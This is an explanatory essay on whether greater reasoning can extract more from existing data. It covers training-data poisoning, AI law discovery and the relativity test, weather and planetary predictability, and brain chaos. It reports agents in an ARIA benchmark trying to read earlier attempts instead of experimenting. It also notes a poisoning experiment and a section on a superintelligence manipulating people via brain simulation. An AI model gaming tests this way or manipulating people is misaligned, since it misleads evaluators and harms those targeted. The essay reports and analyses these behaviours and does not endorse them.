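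This differs from the experiment with handwritten digits, in which training succeeded despite a hundred times as many random examples as clean ones because the right answer was still the most common one for every digit. The planted documents concern a situation that ordinary text hardly ever covers, so there is almost nothing to counteract them. Adding more ordinary text reduces the planted share without supplying evidence about that situation. The planted behaviour in these experiments was deliberately harmless, and the results do not show that every kind of tampering would be as easy.

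A better reasoner could still detect some falsified data that people would miss. Real bags of flour vary in weight, so a long run of entries of exactly 1,000 grams is suspicious. If a forger invents more realistic figures, they also have to fit the mill's sales, deliveries and wheat purchases. The more independent records exist, the harder it is to falsify them all consistently. But knowing that the weights are false does not reveal the true ones. Unlike a faulty scale, a forger can also prepare for checks they know about.

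### Finding laws in measurements

Good measurements of a simple system can be enough for a program to find its laws. For *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009), Schmidt and Lipson recorded the motion of oscillators and pendulums, including a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic. Their program began with random equations, varied and recombined them, and kept those that best predicted how the measured quantities changed in relation to one another. It found expressions for conserved energy, among other laws. The double pendulum took a day or more, or about 7 to 8 hours when the program could reuse terms from equations for simpler pendulums. BBC Science Focus reports that in 2018 MIT researchers built a more advanced "AI physicist", which found the laws of several simulated worlds from the motion of a ball bouncing in each, and could combine laws into more general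 theories.

These programs had a lot of human help. Schmidt and Lipson chose equipment on which friction and air resistance had little effect, decided which positions and speeds to record, and told the program to look for quantities that stay constant. Historically, working out what to measure and what to ignore was a large part of the discovery.

A model can predict accurately without having found the law behind the data. In *What has a foundation model found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues at Harvard and MIT trained a network similar to a language model to predict the paths of planets. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* compares their question to the step from Kepler, who described the planets' orbits, to Newton, who found the force behind them. The network predicted orbits well, but when the researchers adapted it to predict forces, its answers implied a law that differed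 from Newton's and changed from one sample of simulated solar systems to another. The network had apparently learned rules of thumb that worked on the orbits it was trained on.

Letting the model choose its own experiments is closer to how scientists work. *Unsatz* (2026) places models in artificial worlds with hidden laws and gives them a limited budget for experiments. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, found an adequate law in 20 of 40 worlds without randomness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 found one in 15.

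| Type of world | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that change over time | 11 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Fixed relations between quantities | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Networks of causes and effects | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Current models can therefore discover some laws that they could not have read about, though they fail about as often as they succeed. The designers of these worlds know that each one has a compact law, but people investigating the real world can't assume that such a law exists.

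Such tests also need to block shortcuts. ARIA (2026), a British government agency that funds research, built a benchmark in which AI agents must work out the rules of hidden simulated worlds. In early runs, the agents could see old logs or shared folders, and some tried to read earlier attempts instead of doing experiments.

### The relativity test

The falling-apple dispute was about whether a powerful reasoner could reach general relativity with much less evidence than physicists had. Asking a current language model can't test this, because the theory appears many times in its training data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much such prior exposure matters. A model with 20 billion parameters had to choose which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the existing theory, in three episodes from the history of science and two invented ones. It chose correctly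 in 87 percent of trials with the real names, but in only 48 percent with every name replaced, about the same as guessing. Relativity was the exception, at 100 percent under all conditions, because the model could recognise the theory from the expression 1/√(1 − v²) alone.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI on all human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He called this the Einstein test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and said that existing systems did not yet produce hypotheses of this quality, according to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026).

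Models trained only on old text already exist, but they are weak. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents one that does about as well as GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, on a test of school science questions. Talkie, the 1930 model from Levine and colleagues, was trained on text too recent for the relativity test, but it gives some idea of what such models can do with unfamiliar material. The researchers showed several models trained on pre-1931 text a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. The successful answers were all single lines or small changes to an example. In one case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

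*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) trained a model of 110 million parameters that learned its astronomy from texts placing the Earth at the centre of the universe. The model occasionally produced phrases suggesting that the Earth moves, but never a coherent argument for it. This is weak evidence about whether the old texts contained enough information to reach the idea, because the model was too small to sustain an explanation over several sentences on any subject.

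Keeping later knowledge out is hard too. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection for anachronisms, but talkie still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. They also used modern Claude models to judge its answers and to hold practice conversations with it, which they admit must have influenced its behaviour. A single footnote by a later editor could spoil a relativity test by revealing the idea, since the main difficulty is thinking of it at all.

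The choice of 1911 also matters because Einstein had already published the starting point of his theory by then. He realised in 1907 that someone in free fall does not feel their own weight, and concluded that acceleration and gravity have equivalent effects. A complete collection of texts from that time would include this idea, so a model that passed would have shown that it could complete the theory, but not that it could think of the starting point.

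Zahavy thinks that language models cannot supply the starting point. He distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction works out what follows from given rules, induction finds a general rule in many examples, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. The Decoder notes that Zahavy accepts that models can do an ordinary form of abduction, choosing the best explanation from a list of known ones, as a doctor does with a diagnosis. But the starting point he has in mind requires an explanation that nobody has yet put into words. He thinks Einstein found one by imagining what a person would physically experience in a sealed box accelerating through empty space, where dropped objects would seem to fall just as they do on Earth.

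However, Einstein's thought experiment involved no new measurements. Whatever he learned from it was already implicit in what he knew, so it is an example of reasoning that extracts more from existing data. Zahavy's argument is about which kinds of machine could reason this way, and does not set a limit for a superintelligence.

A machine might have had reason to look for a new theory even though Newton's made so few errors. Zahavy himself says that an AI could have noticed that the constant speed of light in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism conflicts with Newton's absolute time. A contradiction between two successful theories can signal that something is wrong even when both fit the data, and finding one takes reasoning rather than measurement.

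Zahavy recounts a clearer case of time lost to faulty reasoning. In 1912 and 1913, Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, found an expression for the curvature of spacetime that was nearly right. The two men rejected it because they wrongly believed that it did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. They took about two years to recover from the mistake. A better reasoner with the same data might have avoided it.

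*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests that if AI systems could find simple laws in artificial worlds and rediscover known theories from old texts, but still made no comparable advance in present-day physics, the obstacle might lie in physics itself. The remaining theories could be too complicated to discover this way, or impossible to test with current experiments. A failure by today's historical models would not support that conclusion, because they are too weak to do much reasoning of any kind. The paper mentions one early attempt at the relativity test, called Machina Mirabilis.

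### What a proof settles and an experiment must

Computation can draw out consequences of a theory that its inventor did not expect. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives the example of the expanding universe. In 1917, Einstein found that his equations did not allow a universe full of matter to stay still, so he added a term that did. In 1929, Edwin Hubble established that light from more distant galaxies is more strongly stretched, as the original equations had implied. A reasoner who trusted those equations could have predicted the expansion 12 years earlier. But the equations with the extra term also fitted what astronomers knew in 1917, and astronomers needed more observations to decide between the two versions.

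In the same way, Maxwell's equations implied radio waves that no one had detected. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that a system trained only to predict the electrical measurements of the time might have predicted them perfectly without discovering radio waves. This is a fair criticism of systems that only predict, but a system that also looked for simpler theories could have worked out what those theories implied.

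Checking a mathematical result only requires checking that its conclusions follow from its assumptions. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Google DeepMind also used Lean for a system that solved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, two of which had been open for 56 years, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026).

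A model can generate many proofs, discard those that the proof checker Lean rejects and learn from the rest, without new data from the world. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

Physics has no equivalent check. IO+ also describes a preprint on quantum gravity that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran wrote in November 2026 with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. Chandrasekaran claims to reproduce a known formula for the entropy of black holes and, at low energies, Einstein's equations. Other physicists were divided, and Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems that he attributed to the AI. Even if every calculation is right, physicists already expected a successful theory to give these results. In Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), a theoretical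 physicist who has helped train AI models argues that the field already has several sophisticated candidate theories and lacks the experimental evidence to choose between them. An AI could propose a better theory, but physicists would still lack the evidence to choose it over the others.

In laboratory science, it can also be hard to tell what an AI contributed. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. The *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Experiments can test whether the enzymes work as described, but determining how much Claude inferred for itself requires knowing exactly what the group had told it, which the finished result cannot show.

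## How far forecasts of physical systems can be extended

In the logistic map and in Heninger's pinball game, each extra digit of precision extends the forecast by the same amount, so the growth of errors alone sets no upper limit on how far ahead they can be forecast. But Lorenz argued in 1969 that forecasts of the atmosphere may have such a limit, however good the data become.

### Lorenz's finite horizon

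The atmosphere contains swirling motions of many sizes, from storms thousands of kilometres across to gusts of a few metres, and the smaller ones change faster. An error that affects only the gusts soon ruins the forecast of them, then spreads to motions twice as large, and so on up to the largest weather systems. Measuring smaller motions adds steps to this process, but each added step takes less time than the one after it.

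How much less depends on how the flow divides its energy among motions of different sizes. Suppose the energy falls off as k^(−p), where k is the number of waves that fit into a given distance. Motions of size L then have a typical speed proportional to L^((p−1)/2). They change substantially in roughly the time it takes air to cross them, which is their size divided by their speed and so proportional to

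L^((3−p)/2)

In many turbulent flows, p is about 5/3, which makes this time proportional to L^(2/3). Halving the size then divides the time by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. If an error takes a time τ to ruin the forecast at the largest scale, an error that starts at an infinitely small scale takes

T = τ (1 + 2^(−2/3) + 2^(−4/3) + …) = τ / (1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7τ

Suppose the largest weather systems are 5,000 km across and τ is 5 days.

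| Smallest motions that the data capture | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 5,000 km | 5.0 days |
| 2,500 km | 8.1 days |
| 1,250 km | 10.1 days |
| about 160 km | 12.7 days |
| about 5 km | 13.4 days |
| about 5 m | 13.5 days |

Improving the resolution of the data from 5 km to 5 m would extend the forecast by about two hours. Perfect knowledge of everything smaller than 5 m would add about another minute.

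If p is 3, the motions change equally fast at every size, so each halving adds another 5 days and the total has no limit. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, describe Lorenz's finding that only flows with p above 3 might be predictable without limit. According to Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, p is about 3 for atmospheric motions larger than some 400 km and about 5/3 for smaller ones. The table uses 5/3 throughout, so it understates the value of better data about large weather systems. The steeply diminishing returns it shows apply only to motions smaller than a few hundred kilometres.

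Lorenz based his argument for a limit on weather prediction on a simplified model of turbulence, so it does not prove that the real atmosphere has such a limit. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite critics who note that the model left out important atmospheric processes, an omission Lorenz later acknowledged. They also trace the familiar two-week limit to an earlier report, published in 1966 by Jule Charney and others. Its estimate came from an early atmospheric model in which errors doubled every five days.

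### The record of weather forecasting

Forecasters often score a forecast by how well its predicted departures from normal conditions correlate with the actual ones, and usually call it useful while the correlation is at least 0.6. Zhang and colleagues found that, by this measure, the best global forecasts were useful for about 10 days, up from 7 days three decades earlier. Hurricane forecasts improved at a similar rate, and five-day forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks in 2016 had a smaller average error than two-day forecasts in 1990.

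To estimate how long this progress could continue, Zhang and colleagues used the 9 km model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They ran ten 20-day forecasts from each of six dates, with starting states that differed by about as much as the uncertainty in current estimates of the atmosphere. They then repeated the runs with differences a tenth as large. Reducing the differences extended useful forecasts by up to five days, but had much less effect on forecasts of small features such as thunderstorms.

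By day 15, even the more precise runs from late December 2015 differed from one another almost as much as randomly chosen weather for that time of year. One of these runs predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe, which actually had a cold surge, and extreme cold across most of the United States.

These experiments measure how fast a model's forecasts diverge from one another, not how fast they diverge from the real atmosphere. They also cover only six start dates in two short periods. *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) describes a published comment in which Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the methods. Vonich and Hakim cite other simulations that give somewhat longer limits, of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

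Simulations also suggest how a tiny error could spread so fast. According to Selz and Craig, it first grows in rain clouds, where condensing water releases heat, and within 6 to 12 hours the forecast clouds are unrelated to the real ones. Waves in the air then carry the error outward, and it grows until it affects weather on the scale of the whole planet. Current forecasts mostly skip the early stages because they start with large errors in the positions and strengths of whole weather systems. Selz and Craig estimate that the fast growth of small errors takes over when the initial error is reduced to about a tenth of today's.

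If these estimates are right, a superintelligence with much better instruments could extend useful forecasts of daily weather from about 10 days to about 15, but not much further.

### What AI weather models have added

Traditional weather models solve the equations of fluid motion. Since about 2022, researchers have also trained neural networks to predict the next state of the atmosphere from records of past weather. Google DeepMind's *GraphCast* (2022) produced a 10-day global forecast in under a minute and was significantly more accurate than the best conventional single forecasts on 90 percent of 1,380 measures.

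Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, report that leading forecasting centres are putting AI models into operation. ECMWF has one called AIFS, and *AICON* (2026) presents another operational global model. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also note that AI models struggle to forecast extreme events unlike any in their training data.

The progress has three sources, which affect the horizon differently, and one is better models. AI models generally start from the same kind of estimate of the atmosphere as conventional ones, so their greater accuracy comes mostly from how they use that estimate. So far, they have improved forecasts within the existing range more than they have extended that range. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather, a leading AI model from 2023, stayed useful for 9.3 days, close to the 10 days that Zhang and colleagues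 gave for the best conventional forecasts. The two figures come from different tests, so the small difference between them means little.

Better data extend the forecast horizon more directly. Zhang and colleagues found the greatest improvement in the Southern Hemisphere, where weather stations are sparse but satellites now provide dense coverage. Their simulations used the same model throughout, so the five-day extension came entirely from a better starting state.

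The third source is ensembles that need less computation. An ensemble is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) reports that each experiment with Pangu-Weather took 16 hours of processor time, compared with 2,900 hours for a conventional model of similar resolution and 1.3 million for a version detailed enough to simulate storm clouds. Averaging an ensemble removes features that differ between its members, and Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that this keeps forecasts useful for up to about 23 days. However, the average shows only broad patterns, not the location of a particular storm.

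Large ensembles are most useful for estimating the chance of rare events. If a flood has a 1 percent chance, an ensemble of 50 forecasts has about a 60 percent chance of including no floods, while about ten forecasts in an ensemble of 1,000 will include one. But the estimate's accuracy is limited by the model, and a model whose forecasts diverge too slowly will give too little weight to unlikely outcomes.

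### The missing butterfly effect

Selz and Craig tested whether Pangu-Weather reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors. They ran ensembles from one date in June 2021, first with realistic differences between starting states and then with differences a thousandth as large. With realistic differences, Pangu-Weather's forecasts diverged at about the same rate as those of ICON, a conventional German model. With tiny differences, ICON's forecasts diverged extremely fast in the first few hours, but Pangu-Weather's diverged hardly any faster than they had with realistic differences. After three days, the differences between Pangu-Weather's forecasts were about 300 times smaller than they should have been.

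A forecaster who used Pangu-Weather to measure the limit would find none, because at the rate its errors grew after the first day, every tenfold reduction in the initial error would add about two more days. Selz and Craig's 2026 follow-up repeated the test with different sizes of initial error and six AI models. ICON's horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days, but Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a much larger model, showed no sign of a limit.

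Some of the other AI models, including GraphCast, did show a butterfly effect, but it came from rounding errors that made their forecasts diverge. Calculations on graphics chips introduced these errors, which were larger than the tiny differences under study. For two of the models, the effect disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on ordinary processors.

Newer models designed to produce ensembles have a similar problem. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them from one start date. In all four, errors moved to larger scales over several days, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth of small errors poorly. Forecasts from NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a neural network, began with far too little variation at scales of about 400 km, and it remained too low.

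Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the AI models both forecast well and miss the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small, fast motions. The models therefore learn the average effect of those motions on large weather systems, but not how errors in the small motions grow. To test this, the researchers used a simple mathematical system that Lorenz devised, with 8 slow variables for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones for small-scale motion.

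One study trained networks of the same design on data with different amounts of detail. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables with errors about a seventh as large as those of a network trained on complete data. Small errors also grew about eight times more slowly in the less detailed network than in the true system. The network trained on complete data, despite its larger forecast errors, reproduced something like the butterfly effect.

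Pangu-Weather, which has separate networks that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours, shows a similar pattern. Used alone, the 24-hour network gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for 2.0 days, but error growth in the 1-hour network is closer to that in ICON. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with Lorenz's system, because the 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps and can add a new error at each one.

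These results partly support the view that better reasoning can extract far more from existing data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10^30 years of data. That estimate assumed a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today. Neural networks, which can learn general patterns from days that differ, needed only about 40 years. But they did this by learning which details to ignore, which does not make those details predictable.

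### A 30-day forecast made in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim claim that the atmosphere may be predictable for far longer than two weeks. They started GraphCast from a standard estimate of the atmosphere on a past date, compared its forecast with the weather that followed, and calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times for each of 732 start times, two a day throughout 2020.

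Adjusting the starting states reduced the squared error of the 10-day forecast by 86 percent on average and by at least 77 percent in every case. For 61 of the start times, the adjustments fitted the forecast to the 32 days of weather that followed, and these forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

No forecaster could have made these forecasts at the time, because choosing the starting states required knowing what happened next. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only that such starting states exist. This is surprising because GraphCast's grid points are about 100 km apart, so its starting states contain no small-scale detail. In a deterministic system, a perfect model that started from the exact state of the atmosphere would always be right, but if small-scale errors ruin all forecasts within two weeks, no starting state without that detail should give a good forecast for a month.

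However, an adjusted starting state can improve a forecast without being closer to the true one. GraphCast may lack the rapid growth of small errors that is thought to set the limit. The adjustments may also compensate for errors in GraphCast itself, or fit details of one particular month that are unrelated to the true starting state.

Vonich and Hakim reply that their adjustments could not simply have stored the 32 days of weather they were matching, because they adjusted only about 1.6 percent as many numbers as those days contained. They also note that, on average, the changes strengthened the large tropical circulation of rising and sinking air, which other evidence suggests is too weak in the standard estimate. In 12 cases, they got similar results using a different record of past weather.

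But the improvement was much smaller when they gave GraphCast's adjusted states to Pangu-Weather. At four days, the adjustments reduced GraphCast's error by 62 percent and Pangu-Weather's by 21 percent. This is partly because Pangu-Weather could use only some of the adjusted values, but a real correction to the starting state should still help both models.

Longer forecasts also require more precise adjustments. In GraphCast, small errors double about once a day after the third day, so an error that must stay small until day 30 doubles about 27 times, growing by a factor of more than 100 million. Vonich and Hakim had to double the number of binary digits in their calculations to extend the adjustment beyond two weeks. Even if the adjusted states are real corrections, no foreseeable instrument could measure the atmosphere that precisely.

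In a later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. For each of 36 start dates, they fitted a small correction (about 90,000 parameters) to the network. This reduced the 10-day error by 86 percent, about as much as adjusting the starting state had. The later weather was therefore not enough to determine whether the original forecast had failed because of a wrong starting state or a wrong model, which is a problem of identifiability.

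Vonich and Hakim used a second model, Pangu-Weather, to help separate the effects of the starting state from those of GraphCast itself. They adjusted the starting state and GraphCast together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. They measured how much the new starting states alone reduced error, on average, over ten days.

| Test for accepting a change to the starting state | Improvement in GraphCast | Improvement in Pangu-Weather |
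|---|---|---|
| It improves GraphCast's forecast | 79% | 14% |
| It improves both models' forecasts | 31% | 21% |

Most of the original improvement therefore seems to have been specific to GraphCast, and even the rest may reflect errors that both models share. Vonich and Hakim now write that possible overfitting "raises uncertainty" about whether their 30-day result shows a longer limit.

The evidence for a limit of about two weeks also comes from models, because nobody can change the real atmosphere by a known tiny amount and compare it with an unchanged copy. Hassanzadeh and colleagues make the related point that disagreement with a conventional model does not by itself prove an AI model wrong. But the limit in conventional models has a physical explanation, and the 30-day forecasts are not yet good evidence against it.

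### Planets and three-body systems

The motion of the planets is also chaotic, but errors in their predicted positions grow far more slowly. In 1989, the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that these errors grow about tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position becomes 150 metres after 10 million years and 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million. Over a thousand years, chaos increases an error by only about 0.02 percent, so it hardly affects predictions of eclipses on that timescale.

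Better measurements would help little with much longer forecasts. The Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^−35 metres, is the scale at which physicists expect ordinary ideas of distance to break down. The distance from the Earth to the Sun is about 10^46 times larger. At Laskar's rate, an error of one Planck length would grow to the Earth–Sun distance in about 460 million years, but the Sun should last about another 5 billion years.

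Astronomers can still estimate the odds of later events. In 2009, Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated the next 5 billion years 2,501 times from almost identical starting states. In about 1 percent of the simulations, Mercury's orbit became elongated enough to hit Venus or the Sun. More computation made this estimate possible but could not show which outcome will occur.

Three bodies of similar mass can be much more chaotic. In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length* (2020), Boekholt and colleagues simulated three bodies that start at rest and fall towards one another. They ran each simulation forwards and then backwards. The bodies return to where they began only if the calculation is precise enough to stop growing errors from preventing it. For three massive black holes, they estimated that up to 5 percent of such systems would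 need precision finer than the Planck length. A follow-up, *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II* (2023), describes these systems as fundamentally unpredictable.

Other three-body systems are much easier to predict. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) reports 102,400 simulations whose neighbouring starting states differed by only 1/320 of the Planck length. Even at this scale, the simulations suggested a mixture of chaotic and regular regions. A tiny disturbance can change the final outcome in a chaotic region, but not in a regular one. The simulations use Newton's laws at distances where nobody expects them to hold, so they show how sensitive the equations are, not what happens in nature at that scale.

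### Models trained on many chaotic systems

A forecaster often has to work out a system's laws from a record of its behaviour, and AI models have recently become better at this. In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained a model on 20,000 artificial chaotic systems. The model could then forecast a system it had not seen from a stretch of that system's data, without further training. It also worked on some measurements from real experiments and on a more complicated class of equations than any in its training data.

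Researchers often measure such forecasts in Lyapunov times. One Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of e, so researchers can use it to compare fast and slow systems. By the horizon formula, a starting error of 1 percent of the system's range allows a forecast of at most about ln 100, or 4.6, Lyapunov times on average, and an error of one part in a million allows about 14. A model like Panda can approach these limits by learning the system's behaviour more accurately, but exceeding them requires more precise data about the present state.

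Accurate short forecasts do not guarantee good long-run statistics. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tested Panda on a model of a food chain. Panda predicted several population cycles accurately, but over longer periods its forecasts could settle towards constant values while the true populations kept fluctuating. It therefore could not reliably predict whether the food chain would collapse.

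*True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (2025) presents DynaMix, a model designed to reproduce the long-run behaviour of systems it was not trained on. On 54 systems, its ten-step forecasts were about as accurate as those of the strongest competing models, including models built mainly for short forecasts.

### When the model itself is wrong

An ensemble shows how uncertainty about the starting state affects a forecast. It does not show the effect of a mistake in the equations, because every run contains the same mistake. Averaging the runs can't remove the resulting bias, just as averaging repeated readings can't remove the kitchen scale's offset.

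In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014), the philosopher Roman Frigg and colleagues imagined an apprentice who has unlimited computing power and knows the exact laws, but has imprecise data. He can calculate reliable probabilities by following every starting state that fits the data. A second apprentice has the same computing power and data but slightly wrong laws, so his probabilities can be badly misleading.

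A small change to the logistic map shows how this happens. Suppose the forecaster uses the usual rule, 4x(1 − x), while the true rule is

x → 0.9 × 4x(1 − x) + 0.1 × (16/5)(x − 2x³ + x⁴)

For the same x, the two rules never differ by more than about 0.005. Starting both from exactly 0.2 gives the following values.

| Step | Forecast | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.635 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.790 |
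| 6 | 0.971 | 0.896 |
| 7 | 0.113 | 0.370 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.931 |

If the forecaster knows only that the starting value is between 0.1999 and 0.2001, an ensemble of forecasts for step 8 will lie between about 0.37 and 0.43. The forecaster will be almost certain of a value that is completely wrong, and a million more runs would not correct the error.

Better reasoning can help more with this kind of error than with an imprecise starting state. A forecaster who can measure x to within 0.001 would notice the discrepancy after the first step, and could work out how to correct the rule by comparing many one-step forecasts with what happened. This is much harder for the atmosphere because its starting state is also uncertain. Vonich and Hakim found that errors in the state and in the model could offset each other. They also cite earlier work showing that model error limits how long a forecast can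 stay close to the real weather, whatever starting state is used.

Philosophers disagree about how often small mistakes in a model ruin its forecasts, a problem some call the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect. In a 2019 reply, Lukas Nabergall, Alejandro Navas and Eric Winsberg argued that examples like the altered logistic map show that the effect can happen, but not that it is common. They also argued that existing theorems do not establish a general hawkmoth effect, partly because whether the effect occurs depends on what counts as a small change to a model.

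Weather models represent clouds only approximately, yet their forecasts stay useful for about ten days. Forecasters can check these forecasts against new observations every day and correct persistent mistakes. They have far fewer chances to check forecasts that look decades ahead, so a mistake in the model could go unnoticed for much longer.

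## How predictable people and societies are

Weather forecasters can start from well-tested equations. Nobody has comparable equations for a person or a society, so a forecast of human behaviour can easily fail because the model is wrong. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain adds a further limit that a better model could not remove.

### Chaos in the brain

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) gathers the evidence, much of it from a 2003 review of experiments. Even a single neuron can behave chaotically. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for a patch of a squid's giant nerve fibre have only four variables, but can produce steady, regular or chaotic activity. In a small network of guinea pig neurons, errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

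Chaos in the nervous system can also switch on and off. Experimenters flashed a light at the retinas of salamanders and people. Below 9 flashes a second, every flash produced the same response. Above 9, the response repeated every two flashes, above 12 it repeated every four, and above 15 it became chaotic. In rabbits, the part of the brain that handles smell normally fires chaotically but settles into a regular rhythm when the rabbit recognises a smell.

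The evidence for the whole human brain is less clear. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined activity of millions of neurons, and researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or noise. Recordings of epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, with errors doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. A researcher quoted by RIKEN (2024), a Japanese research institute, says the question of chaos in the brain is "still a debate".

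AI Impacts concludes that where a brain is chaotic, even the most exact copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. The horizon formula gives similar times. An error of one part in a million has to double 20 times to fill a system's range, which takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds at the guinea pig rate and 6 to 10 seconds at the seizure rate. Both are too short to forecast a conversation neuron by neuron. But these rates describe neural activity rather than decisions, and two copies of a brain whose neurons fire at different moments might still give the same answer to a question.

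Tiny errors can affect behaviour if nothing corrects them along the way. A computer's circuits hold each bit at 0 or 1, so small disturbances don't change its calculations. AI Impacts thinks the brain has no level of organisation that always provides this protection, but admits that an unbroken chain of chaos from atoms to behaviour is hard to demonstrate. It also calls the strong claim that human behaviour is unpredictable in the long run "clearly false", because people can predict some of it far in advance.

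Copying a brain is hard for reasons besides chaos. Biologists have known all the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but AI Impacts reported in 2023 that no simulation behaved like the worm, partly because of a lack of funding.

### Manipulation without an exact copy

A superintelligence might try to manipulate someone by simulating their brain, testing many messages on the simulation and sending the one that worked best. AI Impacts argues that this would fail if the simulation soon diverged from the person, so people may be harder to manipulate than some writers on AI assume. It suspects that the limit on manipulation is fairly low, but says it has not done the obvious check of how well the most skilled human brainwashers do.

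However, a manipulator needs only the odds of each response. Suppose a superintelligence runs 1,000 simulations of a person from slightly different starting states, and the simulated person agrees to a request in 600 of them after one message but in only 300 after another. The superintelligence cannot tell what the real person will do, but it can choose the message more likely to work. AI Impacts replies that the odds themselves may shift chaotically, or depend on which of several patterns the brain is in. Rules of thumb about people might then work better than a detailed simulation, just as climate averages outperform a weather model beyond the range of its forecasts.

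Several readers of Heninger and Johnson's introductory post thought exact prediction was the wrong standard. One wrote that forecasting a particular person's exact thoughts days ahead "would be a crazy thing to expect anyway". Another pointed out that many people are already good at manipulating others without simulating anyone's neurons. If a swindler emails a million people and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being fooled, the number of victims will be about 10,000, give or take 100, although nobody can predict who they will be. A third reader found the argument mildly reassuring. If chaos in the mind means a manipulator has to keep intervening, some time away might be enough for the influence to wear off.

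Brain recordings suggest that chaos and predictable behaviour can coexist. In *A week in the life of the human brain*, Wang describes 3 to 12 days of continuous recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 20 people as they talked, used digital devices and slept. Their brain networks formed stable states that predicted behaviour. When behaviour changed, the networks went through short bursts of rapid activity that Wang calls chaotic.

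Heninger and Johnson note that people can predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, which works because human brains are alike. Their argument therefore rules out exact long-range forecasts of a brain but leaves open how well anyone could predict what people do. Social scientists have measured how predictable several kinds of behaviour are.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

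In the Fragile Families Challenge, held in 2017, 160 teams competed to predict how the lives of children and their families would turn out. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. The data came from a study of 4,242 families who had a child in a large US city around 2000. For each family, the teams had 12,942 variables from interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age 9.

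The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship and whether it had been evicted, and whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. They could see these outcomes for half of the families. The organisers judged the predictions on 1,591 other families, whose outcomes they had kept secret.

The score was

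R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always predicting the average)

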